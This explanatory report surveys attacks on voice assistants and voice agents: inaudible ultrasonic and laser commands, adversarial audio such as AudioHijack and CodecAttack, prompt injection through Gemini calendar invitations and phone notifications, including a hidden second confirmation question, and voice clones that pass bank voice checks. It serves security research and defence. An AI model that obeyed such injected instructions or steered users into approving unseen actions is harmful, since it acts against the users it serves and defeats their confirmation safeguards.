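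A tester can also inflate a result by running a first round of attempts and then testing only the inputs that worked. For each AudioHijack misbehaviour, for example, Chen and colleagues took 50 trials that had succeeded locally and tried them on commercial voice agents. Suppose that 20 of 100 recordings work on a local model, and 15 of those 20 also work on the product. The success rate is 75% for the selected recordings, but 15% for all 100 if the rejected recordings would have failed on the product. A good report gives both figures, because an attacker who can test recordings locally first will get close to 75% on the live service but has to pay for making all 100.

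Another error is to test an open model, which anyone can download, and then draw conclusions about a commercial service. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and found that 47.2% extended their findings to other models without enough evidence. A result on an open model is a good reason to test the commercial service, but it doesn't replace that test.

A count of attempted attacks does not show how many succeeded, so it would be misleading to read Microsoft's count of 31 companies as a count of successes. Defenders can make a similar mistake if they count the accounts they remove but not the fake activity that remains. In the 2025 test, the Russian social network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the fake activity on its posts was still there after four weeks.

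Operators often count only the fraud they detect. Figures from the music service Deezer, for example, can include only the fraudulent plays it has identified. If a company's fraud rate jumps when it installs a better detector, earlier fraud may have gone uncounted. In the 2025 test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts across the seven platforms were gone after five weeks, so a count of removed accounts would have missed about half.

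Finally, a result may describe a version of a service that is no longer in use. A missing date or version is a warning sign, and Evertz and colleagues found that 73.6% of the papers they examined did not identify the model precisely enough for someone else to repeat the work. When the Siri and Alexa researchers tried an earlier attack on Alibaba's speech recognition service, it failed on all ten commands, and they suspected that Alibaba had updated the service. On YouTube, the share of fake activity that remained after four weeks fell from 79% in 2024 to 56% a year later.

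### Tests that affect other people

Arp and colleagues accept that simulation is sometimes the only option because a live test would be unethical. Live ranking tests are especially hard to contain, because a test kettle that reaches the top ten displaces a real seller's product, and the fake clicks can go on affecting the rankings after the test. An operator can avoid most of this harm by training a separate copy of the recommender on the real log and the fake clicks, and showing its lists only to test accounts. But real shoppers never see the kettle's new position, so the test misses any extra clicks that a higher rank would have brought.

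Outside testers can't make such a copy, so they should promote only their own items, stop as soon as they can measure an effect, and give the operator a list of the accounts they used. Anyone testing hidden commands should play them in a closed room to people who have agreed to take part, and not put them in a public video.

A test may be illegal even if the tester owns the account, because the servers belong to someone else. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and many other countries have similar laws. Creating fake accounts also usually breaks a platform's terms. The safest course is a written agreement with the operator that lists the systems, accounts and dates. Some companies give standing permission for security research, but a tester has to check whether it covers manipulating a ranking as well as looking for software bugs.

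Buying manipulation from real suppliers makes a test more realistic but also funds them. It may also be illegal. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn of possible problems with EU sanctions where suspected Russia-based suppliers use major cryptocurrency exchanges.

### What only the operator can measure

Outsiders usually see only the beginning and end of an attack. An operator can also see what a smart speaker understood, which shoppers saw the product being promoted, how many bought it, and when the fraud team first became suspicious. With these records, the operator can measure each step of the attack for the same set of attempts. Outsiders rely on what companies publish, which varies. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that Meta reports removals for Facebook but gives no equivalent figures for Instagram.

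An operator can also estimate how much fraud it misses by investigating a random sample of the accounts that its detector considers genuine. Suppose a site has a million accounts and its detector flags 10,000 of them, all correctly. Investigators check 500 of the remaining 990,000 and find five fakes. That suggests about 9,900 undetected fake accounts, so the detector has found about half of the total. Because the estimate is based on only five fakes, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 3,000 to 23,000. The true figure could be higher still, because the investigators may not recognise every fake account they check.

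## Hidden and injected commands to voice assistants

The simplest way to attack a voice assistant is to speak to it. Two incidents in 2017 showed that the person talking doesn't need to be in the room or mean any harm.

In January 2017, a San Diego television station reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Amazon Echo, a home speaker that runs the Alexa assistant. The presenter repeated roughly what the girl had said, including the word "Alexa", and viewers complained that their own speakers had then tried to order dollhouses. It isn't clear that any of these orders went through. Amazon replied that Alexa asks for a spoken "yes" before buying anything, that customers could set a code or switch off voice purchases, and that they could return accidental orders for free.

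Three months later, Burger King did the same thing on purpose. At the end of a 15-second advert, an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper burger was, and Google Home speakers near a television began reading out the Wikipedia article on it. Anyone who could edit Wikipedia could therefore influence what the speakers said, and pranksters soon changed the article to claim that the burger contained cyanide. Within about three hours, the speakers stopped reacting to the advert, though they still answered the same question from a person. Google had apparently blocked only that recording, and Burger King got around the block that night with new versions in different voices.

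Amazon described a broader defence in 2019. Alexa can compare the audio a smart speaker picks up with stored fingerprints of known adverts. When many speakers wake at the same moment, it can also compare their recordings with one another. If the recordings match, they probably come from a broadcast, and the speakers ignore the command. An online video is probably harder to catch this way, since people watch it at different times.

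Everyone in the room could hear and understand both commands, so an owner had a chance to object. Researchers have spent much of the past decade looking for commands that owners would miss.

### Commands that owners don't recognise

The garbled 2016 commands described earlier needed only an ordinary loudspeaker near the phone. Both phones in that test are long obsolete, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, write that commands hidden in noise often depend heavily on white-box knowledge of one model.

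Another approach is to use sound that people can't hear at all. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, shifted spoken commands up to ultrasonic frequencies and relied on a flaw in microphones to shift them back down. A perfect microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound. Real ones add a small part proportional to its square. Write *m* for the spoken command and *f* for the ultrasonic frequency that carries it. The sound is then *s* = (1 + *m*) cos 2π*ft*, and its square is

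$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m)^2\,(1 + \cos 4\pi f t)$$

The assistant's filters remove the cosine part because its frequency is too high for speech, leaving ½(1 + *m*)², which contains the original command *m* and some distortion. The microphone thus produces an audible-frequency signal that was not present in the sound reaching it.

The researchers tested 16 devices with assistants that included Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The attack's maximum range varied by device, from 2 cm to about 1.75 metres. In tests on an Apple Watch, a hidden command to turn on airplane mode worked every time in an office but in only 30% of attempts on a noisy street. A portable version of the equipment used a smartphone, plus an amplifier and ultrasonic transducer that together cost a few dollars.

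Microphones that block ultrasound would prevent this, but owners can't add them to a phone they already have. Six years later, researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) demonstrated a related attack called NUIT, for Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan. According to UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, it exploited device microphones and the assistants Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, and an attacker could deliver it over the internet, such as in an online video. If so, the attacker no longer has to stand within two metres of the victim, because the victim's loudspeaker plays the sound.

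*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) showed that light can also carry a command. The researchers varied a laser's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command and pointed it at a device's microphone, which responded as if to sound. A laser about as weak as a laser pointer controlled a Google Home and an early Echo Plus from 110 metres. In another test, the researchers controlled a speaker from a different building, through a closed window. The laser, its electronics and a telephoto lens cost a few hundred dollars. The paper's main results are the distance and laser power at which each device responded, which can't be converted into a success rate per attempt.

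The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and has to aim precisely, so the attack reaches one device at a time. The owner might also see the spot of light or hear the speaker reply. A software update can't stop a microphone from responding to light, though an assistant with several microphones could reject a command that only one of them receives. There seems to be no public retest of current home speakers.

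Adversarial audio is audible but sounds harmless. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, hid commands in songs and played them over the air to Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana. They couldn't see the commercial models' parameters, so they trained a rough local imitation of each target on its answers to about 1,500 queries. They then looked for audio that fooled both the imitation and a more advanced open-source recogniser unrelated to the target.

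At least one recording worked for 98% of the commands, which does not mean that 98% of plays worked. The 2024 tests on Siri and Alexa suggest that the general approach still worked four years later, though with a different method and at very close range.

In the fourth mechanism, a smart speaker carries out commands played through its own loudspeaker. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that this worked on third- and fourth-generation Echo Dots. An attacker could supply the audio from a phone paired over Bluetooth, which requires being nearby, or through a malicious skill (Alexa's equivalent of an app). Distance and room noise hardly matter because the loudspeaker and microphone are in the same case.

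Their attack also defeated the spoken "yes" that Amazon had pointed to in 2017, because the attacker could simply add a "yes" to the recording a few seconds after the order. Anyone at home could still hear the commands, so the best time to attack would be when the house was empty. Amazon said it had fixed the remote route through skills. The Bluetooth route was harder to close, because the speaker is meant to play audio from paired phones.

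### Taking over a voice agent through a recording

Older assistants match transcribed words to a fixed set of actions, so an attacker has to make them transcribe particular words. Voice agents accept a wider range of requests, such as summarising a recording, and the same model that processes the recording also determines whether to send an email.

Chen and colleagues designed AudioHijack for this situation. The attacker can alter only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask about it, but does know the parameters of the model or of a closely related one.

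The attacker first chooses a reply for the model to give, such as a false statement or the text of a tool call. A computer then makes small changes to the recording and repeatedly adjusts them to make a local copy of the model more likely to produce that reply. The model then treats the instruction in its own reply as if the user had given it.

This is harder than attacking an older speech recogniser, for three reasons. Some voice models convert sound into tokens by choosing the nearest entry in a fixed list, and a hard choice of this kind gives no gradient to follow. AudioHijack replaces it during the calculation with a smoother random choice. The attacker also has to allow for requests they can't predict, so the calculation uses many example requests and rewards changes that make the model pay more attention to the recording than to the user. Finally, the changes must not alert the listener,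 so AudioHijack shapes them to resemble the echo of a room instead of adding noise. The calculation minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{reply}} + \alpha L_{\text{sound}} + \beta L_{\text{attention}}$$

The first penalty is high when the model is unlikely to give the chosen reply. The second is high when the recording sounds unlike a natural echo, and the third is high when the model's attention to the recording is too low. The weights *α* and *β* set how much the second and third penalties count.

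On one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for a single request worked with other requests in 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings prepared with many requests did so in more than 77% of trials.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 downloadable models that process audio directly. They chose ten target replies covering five types of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, giving false information, offering a malicious link, and taking on a different identity. They tried each altered recording with 100 requests they hadn't used to prepare it, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether the intended misbehaviour had occurred. Average success rates for the five types were between 84% and 94%, except for SpeechGPT, where they ranged from 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT's list of audio tokens has only 1,000 entries, which leaves the attacker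 less room for fine changes.

The 13,000 trials used about 130 altered recordings, one for each combination of model and target reply. The result is therefore strong evidence that a recording that works will keep working across requests, but weaker evidence about how often a new recording would work.

In separate tests on the three models that can use tools, the researchers tried to trigger web searches, file downloads, and a two-step action in which the model read the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker. Average success rates ran from 79% to 96%, which the paper's abstract gives as the range for the whole study. The lowest single rate was 59%, for Voxtral-Mini on the calendar theft, partly because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

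The attack also worked in longer recordings, although less often. When the goal was to make the smallest model claim to hear nothing, a 15-second altered section succeeded in 97% of trials in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Doubling the altered section to 30 seconds raised the rate for the ten-minute recording to 89%. Preparing a recording took between half an hour and two hours on two professional graphics processors.

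Whether people would notice is less certain. The study involved no human listeners, although Futurism, a news site, called the altered audio "completely undetectable to the human ear". Chen and colleagues used standard numerical measures of sound quality to compare each altered recording with a version of the original to which they had added a natural echo. Speech scored 3.16 on a quality scale that runs to about 4.5. That suggests the altered speech sounds like a recording made in a slightly echoing room, which few people would find suspicious, but it doesn't establish that nobody could hear a difference.

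### The tests on commercial agents

Chen and colleagues then tried the recordings on three commercial models, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI, a French company. Anyone can download models closely related to Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and the smaller Mistral model, Voxtral-Mini, so the researchers used those related models to prepare the recordings. For the larger Mistral model, Voxtral-Small, they reused the recordings made for Voxtral-Mini. The two Mistral models process sound in the same way but contain different language models.

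| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Unauthorised tool use | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These are high rates for a transfer attack, especially because the researchers didn't know exactly how the commercial services describe tools to their models. A malicious link was the hardest to transfer to Voxtral-Small, probably because one wrong character makes a web address useless.

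Each rate comes from 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model, which raises the rates, but perhaps not by much. Voxtral-Mini misbehaved in about 86% of local tool-use trials on average. If the 14% that failed locally would also have failed on the commercial model, its rate would fall from 65% to roughly 56%.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers sent audio files directly to the models through a programming interface and defined the available tools themselves. They did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker in a room, wake a device, or test a finished product connected to a user's email. The rates therefore cover only the model's part of the attack, not end-to-end success in people's homes.

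The number of people whose agents are exposed and vulnerable could matter more than the attack's success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people play a podcast containing an altered section. One in 1,000 asks a voice agent to summarise it, a fifth of those agents run a vulnerable model, and a quarter of those can send email. That leaves 50 people, and a 65% success rate would affect about 32 of them. Raising the rate to 100% would affect about 18 more people, while doubling the number who use agents to summarise podcasts would affect about 32 more.

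Futurism opens its article with a different scenario, in which a background video takes over a smart speaker and gives criminals access to bank accounts. The study didn't test this, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine any complete devices.

The researchers reported their findings to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral didn't respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft replied, according to Futurism, that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. Microsoft describes the test accurately, but it doesn't claim in its reply that the model now resists the attack, and it leaves much of the protection to whoever builds the final product. A company that builds a voice agent on such a model should therefore repeat the test on its own product,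 with its real tools connected.

### Trying to detect altered audio

Chen and colleagues also tested several defences against AudioHijack. Giving the model a written warning with examples of injected instructions lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. This check caught openly malicious replies more often than refusals, which can look ordinary.

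False alarms matter because attacks are probably rare. If one recording in 10,000 is malicious, a check with these error rates would flag about 400 of the harmless ones and have a 28% chance of catching the malicious one. An operator couldn't reasonably block every recording the check flagged.

Another test hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. Adversarial audio tends to be fragile, so a large change suggests an attack. When tuned so that its two error rates were equal, the test missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings. The researchers also adapted WaveGuard, an older defence that distorts the audio slightly, for example by filtering it, and compares the results before and after. The adapted version did little better than guessing, probably because ordinary distortion doesn't remove a change shaped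 like an echo.

The most successful detector examined how the model's attention was distributed. AudioHijack works partly by shifting attention from the user's request to the recording, which leaves a recognisable pattern. The detector found 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The second figure would be lower in ordinary use, where a far larger share of recordings is harmless.

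The researchers then tested an adaptive attack that exerted a weaker pull on the model's attention. It was much more likely to escape detection, with the share of attacks detected falling to 69%, while its success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which many companies that rent a model from another provider don't have.

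### Audio that survives compression

Compression once looked like an easy defence. Most audio on the internet passes through a codec, software such as MP3 that makes files smaller by discarding details people barely notice. Attackers had often put their changes in those details, so compression removed most of the effect in earlier tests.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*. Their method, CodecAttack, alters a codec's internal representation of the audio and then converts the result back to sound, so the changes end up mostly in the parts of the sound that codecs are designed to keep. The researchers also compressed the audio at various strengths while preparing it, so that the attack didn't depend on one setting.

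The tests used three open models in the roles of a bank's telephone agent, a system that screens job interviews, and one that checks uploaded music. An attempt counted as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's chosen text, such as confirmation of a transfer. With moderate compression by Opus, a codec common in calls and messaging, the average success rate was 85.5%.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers prepared a second set of recordings in the same way, except that they changed the sound wave directly. In the banking test on a model called Qwen2-Audio, this older approach succeeded in at most 26% of attempts. CodecAttack succeeded in 80% to 88% of attempts with Opus at the same settings, and in 74% to 90% with MP3, for which it hadn't been prepared. With AAC, another common codec, it succeeded in only 2%.

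Results also varied by model and by the language spoken. On a different model, the banking attack survived AAC compression in 54% to 66% of attempts. In the interview test, where the system's instructions were in English, the uncompressed attack succeeded on the same model 84% of the time when the candidate spoke English and about 21% when the candidate spoke Mandarin. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on compression for protection, or assume that an attack will survive their own codec.

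CodecAttack also produces a much rougher sound than AudioHijack. In the comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the original audio had only about four times the power of the alteration. In AudioHijack's tests, it had 700 to 1,000 times the power, measured against the version with an added echo. Someone listening to a podcast might well notice the alteration, but when an attacker phones an automated bank agent, the audio goes only to the model.

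The attacker needs white-box access to the exact target, because audio prepared for one of the three models failed on the other two. Roh and colleagues also sent everything digitally, with no loudspeaker or microphone. AudioHijack worked on commercial models but wasn't tested against this kind of compression. CodecAttack survived compression, but only on models the researchers ran themselves. A single attack would have to do both to support a claim about phone calls to a commercial agent.

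### Text that a voice assistant reads

An attacker may not need sound. Assistants also read calendars, emails and messages, and strangers can write to all of these.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants by sending calendar invitations with instructions in the title. Nothing happened until the user asked about upcoming events. Gemini then fetched the calendar entries, including the malicious title, and the central model that plans its actions processed the title as an instruction.

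Google had tried to contain this kind of problem by preventing the part of Gemini that reads the calendar from directly starting the part that controls home appliances. But the calendar part's output went to the central model, which could start any part. The researchers instructed the central model to wait for the user's next ordinary remark, such as "thanks", and then act, so the action seemed to follow from something the user had said. Security researchers call this delayed tool invocation.

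In this way the researchers opened a window, turned on a boiler and deleted a calendar event. On Android phones they also opened a web page that revealed the user's rough location, and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They described 14 attack scenarios and recorded videos of the demonstrations, which used only their own accounts and homes.

The attacker needed the victim's email address, a laptop and less than a day's preparation. AudioHijack requires far more, which supports the earlier point that crude methods can be more practical than refined ones. The victim's calendar settings could block the invitation, since users can choose to see only invitations from people they know. A partner, colleague or boss would pass that check, and would have more interest than a stranger in some of the outcomes, such as learning where the victim is.

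Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. They adapted a method from the car industry that combines the harm an attack would do with its likelihood. They scored likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors, and gave most of the attacks these scores:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs the skills of a computing graduate |
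| Opportunity | 3 | The attack is possible at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day |
| User's part | 2 | The user makes a common request |

The average is 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". If any one of the six scores were a point lower, the average would fall to 2.33 and the rating to "likely". The scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often it works or whether anyone would want to carry it out. The researchers showed that the attacks could work on a live product but didn't publish a success rate.

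The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement dated 26 June, Google said that it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's product.

Fifty-two days after that statement, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported a way around the new defences. Its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack that began with a message sent to an Android phone by SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or any other app that shows notifications. When the user asked Gemini to read out the notifications, it also read the attacker's instructions.

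Waiting for the user to say "thanks" now failed every time. By trial and error, the researcher found that Gemini would still open a window if it had just asked whether to do so and the user had said "yes". Google's check apparently compared the user's answer with the assistant's last message, so the researcher made Gemini ask two questions in the same message. The user heard and understood only a harmless one. The other asked for permission to act, in a form the user couldn't hear or couldn't understand. The user's "yes" counted as an answer to both.

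This works especially well on a voice assistant. Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, so the user feels obliged to reply. A driver can't easily check the screen for what else the assistant has written. A confirmation protects users only if they hear the same question that the software records.

The same method made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Neither had worked in the calendar attack. SafeBreach also made Gemini announce invented messages from real contacts. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because they could tell Gemini to use the first sender in the genuine notifications. Faking messages is probably more useful to a criminal than opening a window, since the criminal could send thousands of people at once a fake request from their manager.

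SafeBreach gives no success rates for the attacks that worked. It also sells security testing, so it benefits from public concern about such flaws. Part of one demonstration was staged. To show that a trusted web address could lead the phone into a Zoom call, the researcher set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own address pointed to a local computer.

Google received the report on 17 August 2025 and confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and Google made the fix on its servers. Owners therefore didn't have to update their phones. But a classifier also has to recognise the wording of future attacks, and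 the second attack got past defences that Google had announced less than two months earlier.

### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Access needed | Proximity | Victims per attempt | Evidence on a live product | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech in a broadcast, 2017 | Airtime | None | Every home with an assistant near the television | Attempted orders; a working advert | None known, but one advertiser used it |
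| Garbled speech, 2016 | A phone to practise on | Loudspeaker within 3.5 m | One room, or a video's audience | Two phones, now obsolete | None known |
| Ultrasound, 2017 and 2023 | Ultrasonic equipment, or a video for NUIT | Up to 1.75 m; none for NUIT | One device, or a video's audience | Major assistants | None known |
| Laser light, 2020 | A clear view of the microphone | Up to 110 m | One device | Several home speakers and phones | None known |
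| Commands in songs, 2020 | About 1,500 queries | Loudspeaker in the room | One room, or perhaps a song's audience | Four commercial assistants | None known |
| Speaker commanding itself, 2022 | Bluetooth pairing or a malicious skill | Nearby to pair; none for a skill | One speaker, or a skill's users | Echo Dot; Amazon fixed the skill route | None known |
| AudioHijack, 2026 | Parameters of the model or a close relative | None | Everyone who gives the recording to a vulnerable agent | Three commercial models, but no devices | None known |
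| CodecAttack, 2026 | Parameters of the exact model | None | One call or upload | None | None known |
| Calendar invitation, 2025 | Victim's email address | None | One per invitation, cheap to repeat | Gemini; Google announced fixes in June 2025 | None known |
| Phone notification, 2026 | A way to message the victim | None | One per message, cheap to repeat | Gemini on Android; fixed by November 2025 | None known |

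The last column is weak evidence of safety. If a hidden command succeeds, the operator's log may record only that a user asked for a window to open and that it opened. The owner may assume that the speaker misheard something, and has little reason to report it.

Operators can look for some of these attacks in their logs. After an injection through a calendar or notification, the log should show the assistant reading an outsider's text and then, within a turn or two, doing something the user never mentioned. Counting these cases would give a first estimate of how often such attacks happen. The count would miss sound-based attacks on older assistants, because the log contains a normal-looking command and only the original audio could show that nobody in the room had spoken it.

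## Imitated voices against telephone identity checks

A telephone voice check is supposed to accept only one person, unlike a voice assistant, which usually carries out commands from anyone within range. In KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, points out that the personal data behind ordinary security questions has already leaked, which gave banks a good reason to try voice checks. People who register their voice with Services Australia, the welfare agency, no longer need a PIN or security questions when they call, according to the government website Australian Government Architecture.

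### How a service recognises a caller

Engineers call this speaker verification. At enrolment, the customer speaks for a short time and software reduces the recording to a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes features such as pitch, accent and rhythm. On a later call, the software scores how similar the caller's speech is to the voiceprint, and the service accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. Amazon sold call centres a product of this kind called Voice ID. *AuthenticationConfiguration*, published by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, shows that the operator could set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100.

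If a service always asks for the same phrase, a thief can play back a recording of the customer saying it. A safer design asks for a random phrase and uses speech recognition to check that the caller said it. But a thief can make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech in a particular person's voice, and have it say any phrase. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes current systems that can imitate a new speaker from a small sample without retraining.

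Many services therefore add a separate model, called a detector, that estimates whether a machine produced the speech. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes a second score for this, also from 0 to 100. The two scores measure different things, since a good clone can sound very much like the customer and still contain traces of the software that made it.

### Choosing a threshold

A false rejection happens when the service refuses the real customer, and a false acceptance when it lets in someone else. Here is an invented example with 1,000 calls from customers and 1,000 from impostors, all scored once:

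| Threshold | Customers refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 75 | 30 | 80 |
| 90 | 200 | 10 |

Every row uses the same scores. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors only because it rejects everyone who scores below it, including customers whose scores drop because of a cold or a bad phone line.

Suppose the bank gets 10,000 calls a day from customers and two from impostors. Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 would stop about one more impostor each week, but would also refuse about 12,000 more customers in that week. If each refusal costs $3 in staff time, the change is worth making only if an average break-in costs more than about $36,000.

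The false acceptance rate also depends on who the impostors are. A bank that measures it with strangers speaking in their own voices will learn little about how often its system accepts cloned voices. Testing a detector's threshold this way has the same limitation. King notes that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

### A test of the whole chain

In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada published *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, which tested speaker checks, detectors and speech recognition together. They assumed a thief who has about 15 minutes of the victim's speech and must repeat a random phrase within seconds. The thief learns only whether the service accepted each attempt, and has three or six attempts before it blocks them.

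The researchers used 474 cloned recordings of 48 people, from a public collection made in 2019. The five speaker checks accepted between 60% and almost 100% of ordinary clones, while none of the 14 detectors accepted more than about 4% as genuine.

The researchers therefore altered the clones to remove signs of machine speech that many detectors rely on, such as unnaturally silent pauses. The method didn't depend on any particular detector, so a thief wouldn't have to practise on the bank's own system. The detectors accepted between 12% and 66% of the altered clones, and the speaker checks still accepted most of them.

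To estimate success against a complete service, Kassis and Hengartner counted the share of recordings, *q*, that passed both a given speaker check and a given detector. They multiplied it by 0.86, the average share of altered recordings that two commercial speech recognisers transcribed in the same way as the originals. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - 0.86\,q)^n$$

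These are some of the results:

| Speaker check | Detector | Ordinary clones, 3 attempts | Ordinary clones, 6 attempts | Altered clones, 3 attempts | Altered clones, 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Voice ID | LCNN | 1.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Amazon Voice ID | WAV2VEC | 4.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Amazon Voice ID | AASIST-L | 1.3% | 2.6% | 26.7% | 46.2% |
| Amazon Voice ID | SSNET | 4.4% | 8.7% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
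| Resemblyzer, a free program | WAV2VEC | 5.0% | 9.7% | 15.4% | 28.5% |
| A model the researchers trained | MCG | 5.6% | 10.8% | 91.8% | 99.3% |

The "99%" in the paper's summary and in many headlines comes from the last row. The success rate for a single attempt is about 57%, and the formula gets from there to 99% over repeated attempts by assuming that the attempts are independent. That assumption probably makes the figure too high, because some voices are harder to clone than others.

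Voice ID had no detector at the time, so for the Amazon rows the researchers combined its speaker check with detectors built by academics. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* reports a 10% success rate against Amazon's system in one four-second attack, rising to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. But those figures are close to the results for Voice ID with AASIST-L, a detector that Amazon wasn't using. The actual product was weaker, since it relied on the speaker check alone, which accepted 69% of ordinary clones.

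Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand recordings and kept only the 474 that sounded convincing. This selection raises the success rates for clones made in 2019, but a thief today would have better software and could also discard the unconvincing ones.

The table covers banking apps, which send clean audio over the internet. For telephone calls, the paper reports results only for the detectors. WAV2VEC, the strongest of them, accepted 1.5% of ordinary clones and 6% of altered ones, while seven others accepted 22% to 57% of altered ones.

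A bank may also replay a call if the customer disputes a payment. Kassis and Hengartner asked 20 people to compare pairs of recordings. The listeners judged an altered clone and the real victim to be different speakers half the time, compared with 74% for recordings of two different people. Twenty listeners are too few to give precise rates, but a bank shouldn't assume that its staff would recognise a clone when they replay the call.

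The researchers reported their results to Amazon, which then added a detector to Voice ID. They didn't test it.

### Journalists and their own accounts

Two journalists tried simpler attacks on live services in early 2023. Joseph Cox of Vice recorded five minutes of his speech and uploaded it to a free voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs. After some adjustments, the clone got him into his account at Lloyds Bank, where he could see his balances and recent transfers, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The AI Incident Database records that a Guardian journalist got into his own account at Centrelink, part of Services Australia, with a cloned voice and his customer reference number.

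These tests reached real accounts, unlike Kassis and Hengartner's. But each journalist attacked only his own account and could record as much clean speech as he liked. The results show that a break-in was possible, but not how often one would succeed. Being able to read a list of transactions also does not mean an attacker could move money, which may need a further check.

### Detectors on real telephone calls

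Voice cloning has improved since then, and detectors have to recognise speech from software that didn't exist when they were trained. King considers this the field's hardest problem. In a 2015 competition between 16 research teams, detectors were almost perfect on the types of synthetic speech they had been trained on and very poor on one type they hadn't. King also expects developers to produce sound generators specifically to evade detectors.

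Telephone lines also make synthetic speech harder to detect, because they remove some of the detail in which detectors look for signs of it. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested detectors on calls to a staged call centre. Eighty participants in different countries played customers and fraudsters, chose their own voice-generation tools and used many kinds of phone. Of the 2,263 recorded segments, 1,120 contained synthetic speech, which callers either fed directly into the phone or played through a loudspeaker.

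Detectors trained only on the usual research recordings did much worse on these calls than in the laboratory. Training them also on synthetic speech that had passed through real phone calls helped more than using a bigger model. When set to flag 1% of genuine speech, the best detector overall caught 88.2% of the voices fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, which is the cruder method.

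Delgado and colleagues work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary Nuance sells voice checks, so their results need independent confirmation. Their callers also used ordinary tools, and the test doesn't show how many altered clones the detectors would have missed.

A bank's response to a flagged call matters almost as much as the detection rate. If the bank asks the caller to try again, a thief with a loudspeaker and three independent attempts would get past this detector at least once 56% of the time. If it locks the account at the first flag, the thief's chance of success stays at 24%, but a bank that receives 10,000 genuine calls a day would lock out about 100 customers daily.

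Synthetic speech may be even harder to detect on internet calls. *RTCFake* (2026) presents 600 hours of speech sent through common communication platforms, and warns that the platforms' noise suppression and echo cancellation can hide traces of synthesis while making the voice clearer.

### Suppliers leave the market

Amazon launched Voice ID in 2021 and charged call centres 2.5 cents per enrolment, verification or fraud check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Amazon launches new voice authentication service*. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026. ValidSoft, a competitor, reports that Microsoft has also announced the end of its Nuance Gatekeeper voice products.

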